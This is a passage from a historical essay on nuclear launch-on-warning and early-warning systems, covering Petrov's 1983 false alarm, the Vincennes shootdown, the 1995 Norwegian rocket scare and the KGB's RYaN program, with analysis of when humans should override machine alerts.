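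The November false alarm came weeks after Odom's memo. It partly addressed his complaint about warning, because sensor data quickly showed that the simulated attack was not real. This would have been harder if a sensor had been misreading a real object. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) adds the newer danger that a cyberattack could cause a false alert.

The shortage of time is an objection to launch on warning even if the warning is perfect. Pentagon analysts who studied the option in 1978 accepted that a president could decide within minutes but thought "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". They noted that any successor would have to know the warning systems as well as the president, and that authority would have to pass to the successor very quickly if communications with the president failed.

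The ability to launch on warning probably had some value as a deterrent. The case for using it was much weaker, because doing so would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake to save the missiles whose loss would matter least to the United States.

### Would a president only ratify the machine?

Some critics thought launch on warning took the decision away from people. *‘Launch On Warning’*, an article in Science for the People, a magazine for politically radical scientists, described a system that would leave the launch "entirely to machines", or at most give the president or a stand-in a yes-or-no choice. Opponents later took the issue to court.

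If the president gave no order, the Minutemen stayed in their silos, so the charge is wrong about the default. The president was strictly in the loop, and a missed telephone call would have prevented a launch. SAC's old rule for alerting bombers had the opposite default.

A related criticism is that a president with a few minutes and one source of information can only approve what the machine has found. The rules did require more than one source, under the principle of dual phenomenology, which outlasted the Cold War. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes American warning rules from 2011, which may since have changed. They required warning of an attack on North America to be "unambiguous", while regional commanders, who had less time, accepted more false reports in exchange for speed. The rules also stated that the possibility of anomalous reports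 "can never be eliminated".

The president, however, would have heard all this evidence as a single account over the telephone. Unlike the duty officers, he would have had no sensor data to compare with NORAD's warning, and if a shared fault had misled the officers, nothing in the call would have revealed it.

A president could add political knowledge, such as whether any quarrel might lead to war. The absence of one would be a good reason to doubt an alarm in a quiet week, but a crisis would make a false alarm more believable. This may be why Paul Nitze, a veteran official who worried that the silos were vulnerable to attack, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" during a crisis.

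A president who approved a launch within eight minutes would add very little to NORAD's judgment, so the criticism is about right in that case. It is wrong about a president who refused, because refusing required only doubt and left the submarines available for a later reply. In Robert Gates's account of the night call, Brzezinski used his few minutes to ask for confirmation.

The danger was that circumstances would push the president to approve a launch. Sloss's review warned of a "use or lose" choice. Blair thought that once launch under attack was in the war plan, safeguards such as attack confirmation became weaker. No false alarm of those years led to a missile attack conference, so it is unknown how a president would have responded.

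### How Moscow arranged its launch orders

Soviet planners had even less time and chose to rely less on warning. In the late 1960s rival missile designers fell into a dispute known as the "small civil war", and the government set up a commission to resolve it. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that planners considered launch on warning but rejected it in favor of riding out an attack before retaliating. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. The Soviet Union also had no radars far beyond its borders, so its leaders would learn of an attack too late to decide with any confidence.

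The Soviet procedure had a built-in delay. In peacetime the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. If the General Staff received an alarm and believed it, its duty officer would call the leaders together over a secure network called Kavkaz. The General Secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff probably all had to take part. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command, which unlocked the equipment.

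The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that confirmation, and they could still decline, for example if a single missile looked like an accident. The preliminary command also prepared a reserve command post to act if the leadership was destroyed and further conditions were met.

Waiting for detected nuclear explosions before retaliating greatly reduced what a warning computer could do by itself. A software fault can produce a false signal of a missile launch but is very unlikely to produce false signs of nuclear explosions as well, although the instruments that detect explosions can also fail. Waiting also meant that some warheads would land before any retaliation. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still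 destroy 80 targets in the United States.

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire during an attack instead of after it. Engineers hardened missiles such as the R-36M2 so they could take off among nuclear explosions. According to Khromov, this cost as much as building the hardened silos. The order to fire still had to wait for the first explosions.

On January 13, 1978, a false alarm of a missile attack from China lasted until about seven minutes before the projected impact. The commander of a radar unit in the Far East, while showing a party official around the site, had run the combat computer in training mode without telling headquarters. The alarm reached the General Staff, but nobody started the launch procedure, and the early-warning army's command center called the alarm off.

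Podvig's account is open to doubt. It depends heavily on Khromov and on memoirs, and Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy as the sensors improved. Under Carter, American intelligence reported that up to 70 percent of Soviet ICBMs could be ready to launch in about three minutes, and State Department analysts thought this made launch on warning feasible. But Podvig gives almost the same time for missiles that had already withstood a nuclear strike, with a 90-second pause and 60 seconds to launch. Fast missiles would suit either plan, so their speed doesn't show whether the Soviet Union meant to launch on warning or after being hit.

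Podvig has the better evidence about what the designers intended. But he concedes that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, so its safety depended partly on the leaders keeping to the plan.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

The best-known Russian alarm came after the Cold War, on January 25, 1995, when American and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya. It flew toward the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometers, in view of a Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk. The radar's officers thought the rocket's height and range resembled those of an American Trident II submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022).

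Norway had announced the launch by letter. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), which published the letter, offers two explanations for why the launch still surprised Russia. The letter may have been lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or officials may have registered it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than those in the more than 600 earlier launches from the site. Either way, advance notice helped Russia less than it had helped NORAD during the satellite test of March 1980.

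The next day, President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "little black case" for the first time to contact his commanders, according to the Nuclear Museum. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" and a former Russian diplomat who confirmed that the alarm reached Yeltsin's briefcase. However, several sources agree that officials in Moscow quickly recognized the mistake.

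Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the briefcase at all that day. No informed and disinterested source has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that he saw a demonstration of the terminal the day after the launch. The diplomat's account counts against Podvig's doubt, so the question remains open. It matters less than the story's fame suggests, because under the standard procedure Yeltsin and his commanders could have done no more than send the preliminary command, and no account reports that they did. If Russia still waited for explosions before firing, the CIA official's description is considerably exaggerated.

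### Launch postures in 2025 and 2026

The United States still keeps its ICBMs ready for prompt launch. George W. Bush criticized this readiness as a candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture.

The Trump administration is revising nuclear strategy without a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he was satisfied with the declaratory policy of Trump's first term, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. In August, NBC News reported that Colby wanted less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces.

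The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes the part of the plan that would drop the damage limitation requirement. The association argues that damage limitation gives Russia and China a reason to fire early in a crisis, before American weapons can reach their missiles. Dropping the requirement could therefore make launch on warning less attractive to them. It would not by itself slow an American launch, because the requirement concerns targets and the size of the force. The United States can promptly deliver about 1,800 warheads.

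Russia has moved closer to publicly endorsing launch on warning, although the geography that led Soviet planners to wait has not changed. Its 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it had "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig accepts that this allows a launch based on warning data alone, but suspects it is partly meant to leave an attacker uncertain.

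China appears to be building a launch-on-warning capability from scratch. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire after detecting an attack but before the first warhead exploded. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds and alert a command center in three to four minutes. That would leave about 26 minutes of a 30-minute flight for everything else. Large radars could probably confirm the satellites' data. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require, and the Pentagon thinks it has loaded missiles into more than 100 new silos.

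Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that analysts at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to corroborate the loaded silos, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. A Chinese white paper mentions improvements in early warning and "rapid response", but the Arms Control Association does not consider this a confirmation.

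American officials also describe China's progress with different levels of confidence. The Pentagon wrote that China had "probably made progress" toward the capability in 2024. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Gebara (2026) described a "policy shift" toward launch on warning. The Pentagon's wording is easier to defend, because satellites, silos and a test salvo are evidence of China's capability but offer little evidence of when its leaders would use it.

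## When people overrule or misread the machine

A country that is ready to fire on warning depends on someone to reject a false report within minutes. A person overrides a machine when they know what it has reported, judge the report wrong and act on that judgment instead. An override can correct a sensor's error, but it can also replace good data with a mistake.

Two cases from the 1980s show that people can be either more or less accurate than their computers. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly rejected a computer's warning of American missiles. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, reported that a fighter was diving at them while the ship's computers recorded the aircraft climbing. It was an airliner, and the crew shot it down, killing 290 people.

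### How Oko watched the missile fields

Oko, Russian for "eye", was the Soviet Union's first system of early-warning satellites. Podvig explains that each satellite circled the Earth twice a day in a long, narrow orbit, rising from an altitude of about 600 kilometers to almost 40,000. Its sensors could not pick out a missile against the ground, so near the top of the orbit they viewed the American missile fields across the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would appear against black space. One satellite had this view for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly so that sunlight would not blind every satellite in position at once.

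Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think there was a second protection: the sensors admitted only a narrow band of infrared light, which hot exhaust emits strongly and the atmosphere absorbs. Sunlight reflected off clouds had to pass through so much air to reach the satellite that little of it in that band should have arrived. The air also hid a missile for about the first minute of its flight, which the designers accepted to reduce false alarms.

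Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, both protections failed. According to Forden and colleagues' reconstruction, the satellite Cosmos 1382, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. Their best guess is that high clouds were over Malmstrom. Light from high clouds crosses less air, and because the equinox was so near, the clouds could have acted as mirrors instead of scattering the light in all directions. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer reported one launch and then four more.

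The alignment can be calculated from orbital mechanics, but the clouds are a conjecture. Forden and colleagues found some support for the sunlight explanation in the Soviet decision to station another satellite over the Atlantic the next year, where it could watch the same fields from a different angle. That evidence is weakened by Podvig's account, in which the Soviet Union had registered the orbital position in 1981 and first meant to use it from 1982, so it wanted a satellite there before the alarm. The sunlight explanation is still the most likely one, and Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflections.

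### What Petrov could decide

Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, commanded the shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control station. According to an interview in the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked toward his post when the siren went off, and he shouted at them to sit down and work. A panel in front of him flashed "Start". Petrov recalled that the computer rated the reliability of the alarm as "highest".

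That rating, like NORAD's "high confidence" in the Mount Hebo alarm, did not measure the probability of war. A reflection that closely resembled rocket exhaust could receive the highest rating.

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His orders were to evaluate the satellite data and report to his superiors, as Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) correctly states. An obituary, *Stanislav Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77*, says he decided not to report the alarm at all. That is hard to believe, because the computer automatically passed alarms up the chain, and Forden and colleagues infer from Petrov's own account that the General Staff was calling him for more information. He could decide only what to tell the posts above him, and he told them that the alarm was false.

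The three command posts above him could still have disagreed, and in any case the Soviet plan was to wait for nuclear explosions before firing. But Petrov said in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), "I knew perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct my mistake." He was wrong about the formal chain of command but may have been right about how it would have worked that night. The officers above him were looking at output from the same satellite, and they had little reason to doubt it if the man who ran the station did not.

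### His reasons, and how well they hold up

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. According to RFE/RL, the main ones were that an American attack with only five missiles made no sense, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

Petrov's best reason for thinking the alarm was false was the small number of missiles. His briefings had told him to expect a massive attack, and five missiles could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. This reasoning was not conclusive, however. Forden and colleagues point out, in discussing the Norwegian rocket of 1995, that a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind warning radars ahead of a larger attack. An enemy who knew that Soviet officers expected a massive attack might have launched only five missiles first.

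The lack of radar detections was much weaker evidence at first. Soviet radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that took about 30 to arrive, so they would have detected nothing during the first 15 minutes or so of a real attack. If Petrov decided within a few minutes, the radars could only have confirmed his judgment afterwards.

He had good reason to distrust the equipment. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, spent most of his time adjusting Oko's software, and knew that the system had gone into service before it was fully ready. Only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days, and both of those launched in 1983 before the alarm had already failed. His knowledge of the software was probably more useful than this record, since a satellite that often breaks down does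 not necessarily give false alarms.

Petrov also told David Hoffman of the Washington Post, "I had a funny feeling in my gut" (quoted in a reprint of IEEE Spectrum's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, 2000). This need not conflict with his other reasons, because an expert's hunch may rest on experience that he can only put into words later. But it makes it hard to tell which reasons he had in mind at the console and which he worked out afterwards.

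The evidence from the time consists mostly of the satellite's orbit and the position of the sun. Almost everything known about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave years later, and there appears to be no public log or recording from the control room to check them against. His superiors support his account of the equipment's condition. Podvig cites the 1993 recollections of General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile warning and defense troops, on Oko's breakdowns and software problems. A semi-official Russian history also mentions the alarm, though it dates it to July, and reports that the defense minister had a stern talk with the system's chief designer.

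Investigators then examined Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit Oko had entered service too early.

### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that connected the ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their types. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed afterwards that identifying an aircraft's type was "still a matter for human judgment".

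Aegis also recorded its radar measurements and the buttons its operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used these recordings to reconstruct the events of July 3, 1988, second by second in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The *Vincennes* had been firing at Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz for about four minutes when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force used the same airfield and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

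The first mistake concerned the airliner's identity. An operator selected it on his screen as it took off and sent a radio query, to which aircraft reply automatically with a code. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the device that received replies had to be moved by hand, and the operator left it pointed at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. Unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal to the ship. The operator announced that the aircraft was an F-14, and another operator attached that label to the track on the ship's large display, where Aegis then showed the mistaken label alongside its radar data.

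The second mistake concerned altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, the ship's tactical information coordinator began reporting over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, and he was soon shouting.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian, throughout the flight | Military, matching an F-14 |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
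| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |

The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell toward the sea. At least one member of the crew had evidently remembered a correct reading but mistaken when it appeared.

Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had told his superiors that he would engage it at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The ship and the nearby frigate USS *Sides* sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with their climb to monitor the distress frequency. Rogers turned the firing key when the aircraft was ten miles away.

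Rogers never saw the altitude that Aegis had recorded, so he did not overrule the system. The large screens in front of him could show an aircraft's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. He relied on his chief air defense adviser, who had the correct figure on his own console but did not look at it. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with those people before and found them reliable.

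### Who or what was to blame?

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was convinced an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously made new information fit that belief. Fogarty adopted this explanation but also offered a simpler one. The coordinator may have read out the distance to the aircraft, which really was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and the tapes cannot establish what the coordinator was thinking. If the simpler explanation is correct, an obvious remedy is to show everyone the altitude.

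Senior officers disagreed about whether the error mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that an aircraft could have attacked from either altitude and that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified one as hostile anyway. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, and he concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

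Events aboard the *Sides* partly support Fogarty's view. The ship's captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft not to be a threat, based on its path, the lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and his previous experience. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* emphasizes that he turned his attention elsewhere only seconds before the *Vincennes* fired. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, since the aircraft was not flying toward the *Sides*. Still, it shows that an officer could reach the right answer with the information available in those minutes.

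The Pentagon found no negligence and disciplined no one. Crist had sent the air defense adviser a private letter of censure for not checking the information he gave Rogers, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Iran called the attack reckless, and some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

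Critics had good reason to be suspicious. Crowe had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, and the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted both statements with Fogarty's findings. Fogarty was also on Crist's staff, so the command was investigating its own operation. His finding that the crew misread accurate data is easy to believe because it embarrassed the Navy, but the conclusion that nobody was negligent deserves more doubt.

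Time oversimplified when it reported, after parts of the investigation leaked, that the blame had fallen on the men and not on the machines. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but he also recommended changing the design so that the large display could show altitude and the listening device would follow the selected aircraft. Aegis had measured altitude accurately but showed it on a small screen, while the commander had to look at the large one. Crowe wanted the captain to have some way of separating crucial information from the rest.

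### When is it right to reject a report?

Petrov's success does not prove that he was right to reject the report, since a reckless guess can also turn out well. A fairer test considers only what a person knew at the time. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real threat and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting on the report makes sense when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F ÷ (F + M)

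If acting on a false report would do as much harm as ignoring a true one, a person should act when the threat is more likely than not. If acting on a false report would do nine times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the person should be at least 90 percent sure before acting, so it can be reasonable to reject a report that is probably true.

Petrov had a strong case by this standard for dismissing the alarm. False alarms are far more common than attacks, and confirming a false one might have moved two nuclear powers closer to war. If he wrongly dismissed a real attack, the radars would still have detected it about 15 minutes before impact. The leadership would have had less time to respond, but the Soviet plan did not depend on firing first. Rogers faced a harder choice, because he believed he could lose his ship if he waited, and he could not recall a missile once he fired it.

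A reliable estimate of *p* requires evidence that is independent of whatever may have gone wrong. American officers had such evidence in 1979, when sensors that reported directly to them contradicted NORAD's screens. Petrov had very little, although he could recognize that five launches reported by one satellite might all come from one fault. On the *Vincennes*, three others supported the coordinator's claim that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating what they had heard on the same circuit, the four reports counted as only one piece of evidence, and a single error could affect them all, as in a common-mode failure among processors.

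Knowing how a system fails partly makes up for a lack of independent evidence. Petrov had worked on the software that produced the false warning. The operator on the *Vincennes* either did not know or forgot that his listening device kept receiving signals from the place where he had last set it, and Fogarty asked the Navy to make sure that crews understood the device's settings.

Time matters too, mostly because people have other things to do with it. The adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance, but during those minutes the *Vincennes* was fighting gunboats with a jammed gun and turning so sharply at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the control room. Rogers gave most of his attention to the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger.

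Neither case is good evidence that people override a machine more readily when they do not fear punishment. Petrov rejected the warning without any assurance that he would not be punished, and the officer who suggested a commercial flight spoke up freely. Punishment probably has more effect on the next officer. Anyone at Serpukhov-15 who watched the investigators go after Petrov could have concluded that it was safer to pass on whatever the computer reported.

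### Does adding a person always add safety?

Letting a person veto a machine's alarms reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. The invented warning system described earlier detects 95 of every 100 attacks and gives two false alarms a year. If a reviewer rejects 90 percent of the false alarms and mistakenly rejects 10 percent of the true ones, false alarms fall to one every five years, but the system catches only about 86 attacks in 100. That is probably a good trade-off for a nuclear launch, which nobody can recall, but it may not be for a ship defending itself against a missile seconds away.

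The benefit depends on the reviewer's ability to tell true alarms from false ones. If the reviewer sees only the machine's conclusion and rejects 10 percent of all alarms at random, there are still 1.8 false alarms a year, and the system misses as many attacks as it does with the better reviewer. An alarm that passes the review is no more likely to be real than it was before. Reviewers who accept every alarm add only delay. This problem is related to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it enough.

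The people between the radar and Rogers were passing along measurements rather than reviewing alarms, and each of them could introduce an error that the radar had not made. To get better advice, Rogers had moved his best air defense officer to the seat beside him and left that officer's usual post to someone with little experience. Crist concluded that the change had removed a second check on the information reaching the captain. The coordinator, who thought the new man was weak, took the lead, and everyone accepted his reports.

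## The Soviet computer model of American intentions

Satellites and radars were built to detect missiles that had already been launched. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, also sought strategic warning, which is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack. Its program to detect preparations for an American attack was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It reportedly included a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, to show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt an attacker.

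Moscow had good reason to want earlier warning of an attack. By 1983 new satellites and radars could give it about 30 minutes' notice of American ICBMs, but NATO was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners calculated that these would cut the warning to about eight minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Pershing's official range of 1,800 kilometers was too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists assumed it was 2,500. The KGB also believed that seven to ten days would pass between a NATO decision to attack and the strike. A spy who learned of the decision on the first day would give far more warning than any satellite.

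### Two programs under one name

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said in two secret speeches in March and May 1981 that the main task of Soviet intelligence was now "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published both texts, which largely support the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who defected to Britain in 1985.

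People collected the information. In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its station chiefs in NATO countries a standing assignment with 20 tasks. Some were sensible, such as watching missile depots and the officials who would take part in a nuclear decision. Others concerned blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders. Officers also had orders to track the movement of gold, fine jewelry and rare paintings, presumably because the rich would move their valuables before a war. They had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing.

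According to the Board, the KGB developed the computer model in the mid-1970s and had it running in 1979, after telling the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without one. The model held 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. The Board did not know the individual elements or their weights, but they reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labor force, natural resources and currency reserves.

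The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| 40 | The danger threshold |

The Board gives no other scores. It reports only that the KGB had at first expected technical progress to improve the Soviet position, but that the model showed a decline. The results went to the Politburo once a month.

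If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Board's report also contains the claim that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score crossing that threshold. Censors blacked out the words that introduce this claim, so nobody outside the government can judge where it came from. The claim is hard to reconcile with the Board's findings that the model apparently had no link to military plans and that there was no evidence of the Politburo drawing up contingency plans around it. On those findings, the model had no decision authority, and Soviet leaders were free to ignore its results.

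### What a score of 45 could mean

The KGB inferred American intentions from the model's measure of strength. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. The model's score could not test that assumption, and the United States had not attacked during the 1950s, when it was far ahead in nuclear weapons.

The score could also fall without anyone in Washington becoming more hostile. A Soviet score of 60 would drop to 45 if American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, and to 40 if American power then grew by another eighth. A bad harvest or a slow year in Soviet industry would also lower the score.

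The choice of elements was also odd. Labor and currency reserves matter in a war that lasts years, like the one the designers reportedly had in mind, but they matter very little in a nuclear attack that might be over in a day.

The Board suspected that the model impressed Soviet leaders anyway, because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model appeared to put a confusing question into numbers. The Board also thought that an accurate model would have shown real Soviet weakness. Similar American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. Even so, any American president ordering such an attack would have had to expect about 1,500 warheads in return.

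### How the search produced its own evidence

The human side of RYaN had a different fault, and the KGB's London station is the clearest example. Moscow ordered the station to look for signs of an attack. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on this believed an attack was coming, and two complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. But Moscow wanted reports, so the officers sent what they could find.

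In March 1984 the station sent Moscow a newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, a British air base, in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". It also forwarded news of a local blood donor campaign because blood drives were on the list. Headquarters called that report especially interesting, so the officers knew what to send next.

KGB reports customarily left out specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that an item came from a newspaper, or that the man who sent it thought it meant nothing. In what the Board called a "self-reinforcing cycle", the items seemed to confirm one another and made the leadership more anxious, and headquarters asked for more.

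A calculation with invented numbers shows how far such reports can mislead. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 before a station sends ten reports of things like the blood drive. If such things turn up 90 percent of the time in peace and 95 percent of the time before an attack, each report multiplies the odds of an attack by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06, and all ten raise the chance to about 1 in 580. If a worried reader instead assumes each is twice as likely before an attack as in peace, the ten reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the chance to about one half. Both calculations treat the reports as independent, although the same order from Moscow prompted all ten.

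The role people played in this cycle is well documented, but the computer's role is less clear. The Board writes that even harmless items ended up in "the data base", but it does not explain how they affected the score, and a blood drive would hardly change an estimate of national power.

*Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks in August 1984 between East German intelligence, which Wolf headed, and Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. Shapkin warned against being deceived by a large number of indicators and wanted to keep only those indispensable for a surprise attack. He pointed out that about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might need few of the preparations on the list. Officers abroad would receive assignments derived from the list but not the list itself,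 partly to discourage boilerplate reports.

The National Security Archive cites some of these remarks as evidence of Wolf's skepticism, but the note attributes them to Shapkin. They are more significant coming from Shapkin because he was helping to run the program.

### Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, six weeks after Petrov dismissed the satellite alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, which the National Security Archive (2016) published, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and NATO could not stop them. In the exercise, NATO commanders asked for permission to use a few nuclear weapons on November 9 and followed with a much larger strike on November 11.

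This was mainly an exercise for headquarters staff, but that year NATO added new message procedures and a simulated move through each stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. RYaN's instructions of February 1983 had warned that an attack might come under the guise of maneuvers, and had described NATO consultations about nuclear weapons as a probable stage of immediate preparation for one. A realistic rehearsal was therefore bound to produce some of the signs Soviet officers were looking for.

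The Soviet reaction was unusually large. Aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and other flights stopped from November 4 to 10. The Board concluded that some Soviet forces appeared to be preparing to preempt or answer a NATO strike. It had "little doubt" that Soviet worry about a strike was genuine but could not easily judge how deep it was, because American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

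RYaN's reports on the exercise probably did not cause the alert. KGB headquarters asked its stations about American bases on November 8 or 9, several days after the flights had stopped. The Board offers no evidence that the computer model contributed to the alert.

Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed some of the Soviet activity and recommended against raising American readiness in response. The Board called this advice fortunate but ill-informed, since nobody had told him that Moscow might fear an attack. If he had recommended raising readiness, Soviet officers could have reported a real American alert provoked by their own precautions.

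The Board thought American analysts then also made an error. In May and August 1984 they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, while admitting that they knew little about how those leaders thought. The Board wanted such estimates to list each plausible explanation, with separate weights for its likelihood and for the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Soviet fear might have deserved the most caution in 1984 even if it was the less likely explanation. This advice is sound whether or not the Board was right about Soviet fear.

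### The case that nobody expected war

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) rejects the claim that Able Archer was a near miss. Drawing on archives across the former Soviet bloc, he argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" at the time and that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise concealed an attack. Several other historians, including Mark Kramer and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt that there was a near miss.

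Wolf's note is strong evidence for part of this. The KGB set up its central RYaN division only in July 1984, eight months after the exercise. It had earmarked 300 posts for the whole program, 50 of them in the new division, whose four sections still had tentative names. Shapkin described real-time computer evaluation of reports as something the KGB still had to develop, and warned, based on Soviet experience, that such projects could fail.

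This is hard to reconcile with a model whose results had gone to the Politburo every month since about 1979. The power model and the indicator system may have been separate projects, with the talks in Berlin covering only the indicators. Still, the lack of any mention of a working model in a discussion of RYaN and computers counts against the Board's account. American intelligence received important information about the model only in 1987, and CIA analysts then called its existence "likely". The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* points out that the Board had no original Soviet archives and interviewed no Soviet officials. Its figures for the model are best treated as unconfirmed reports.

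The KGB had certainly begun collecting indicators by then. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that "some" officers abroad had "a few assignments" and reported on them every two weeks. This broadly confirms Gordievsky's account but suggests a more modest effort than the worldwide alarm described in popular retellings.

Soviet leaders' beliefs are harder to establish. Miles quotes Andropov telling the East German security minister in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov then added "Maybe I am wrong", according to the National Security Archive's version of the record.

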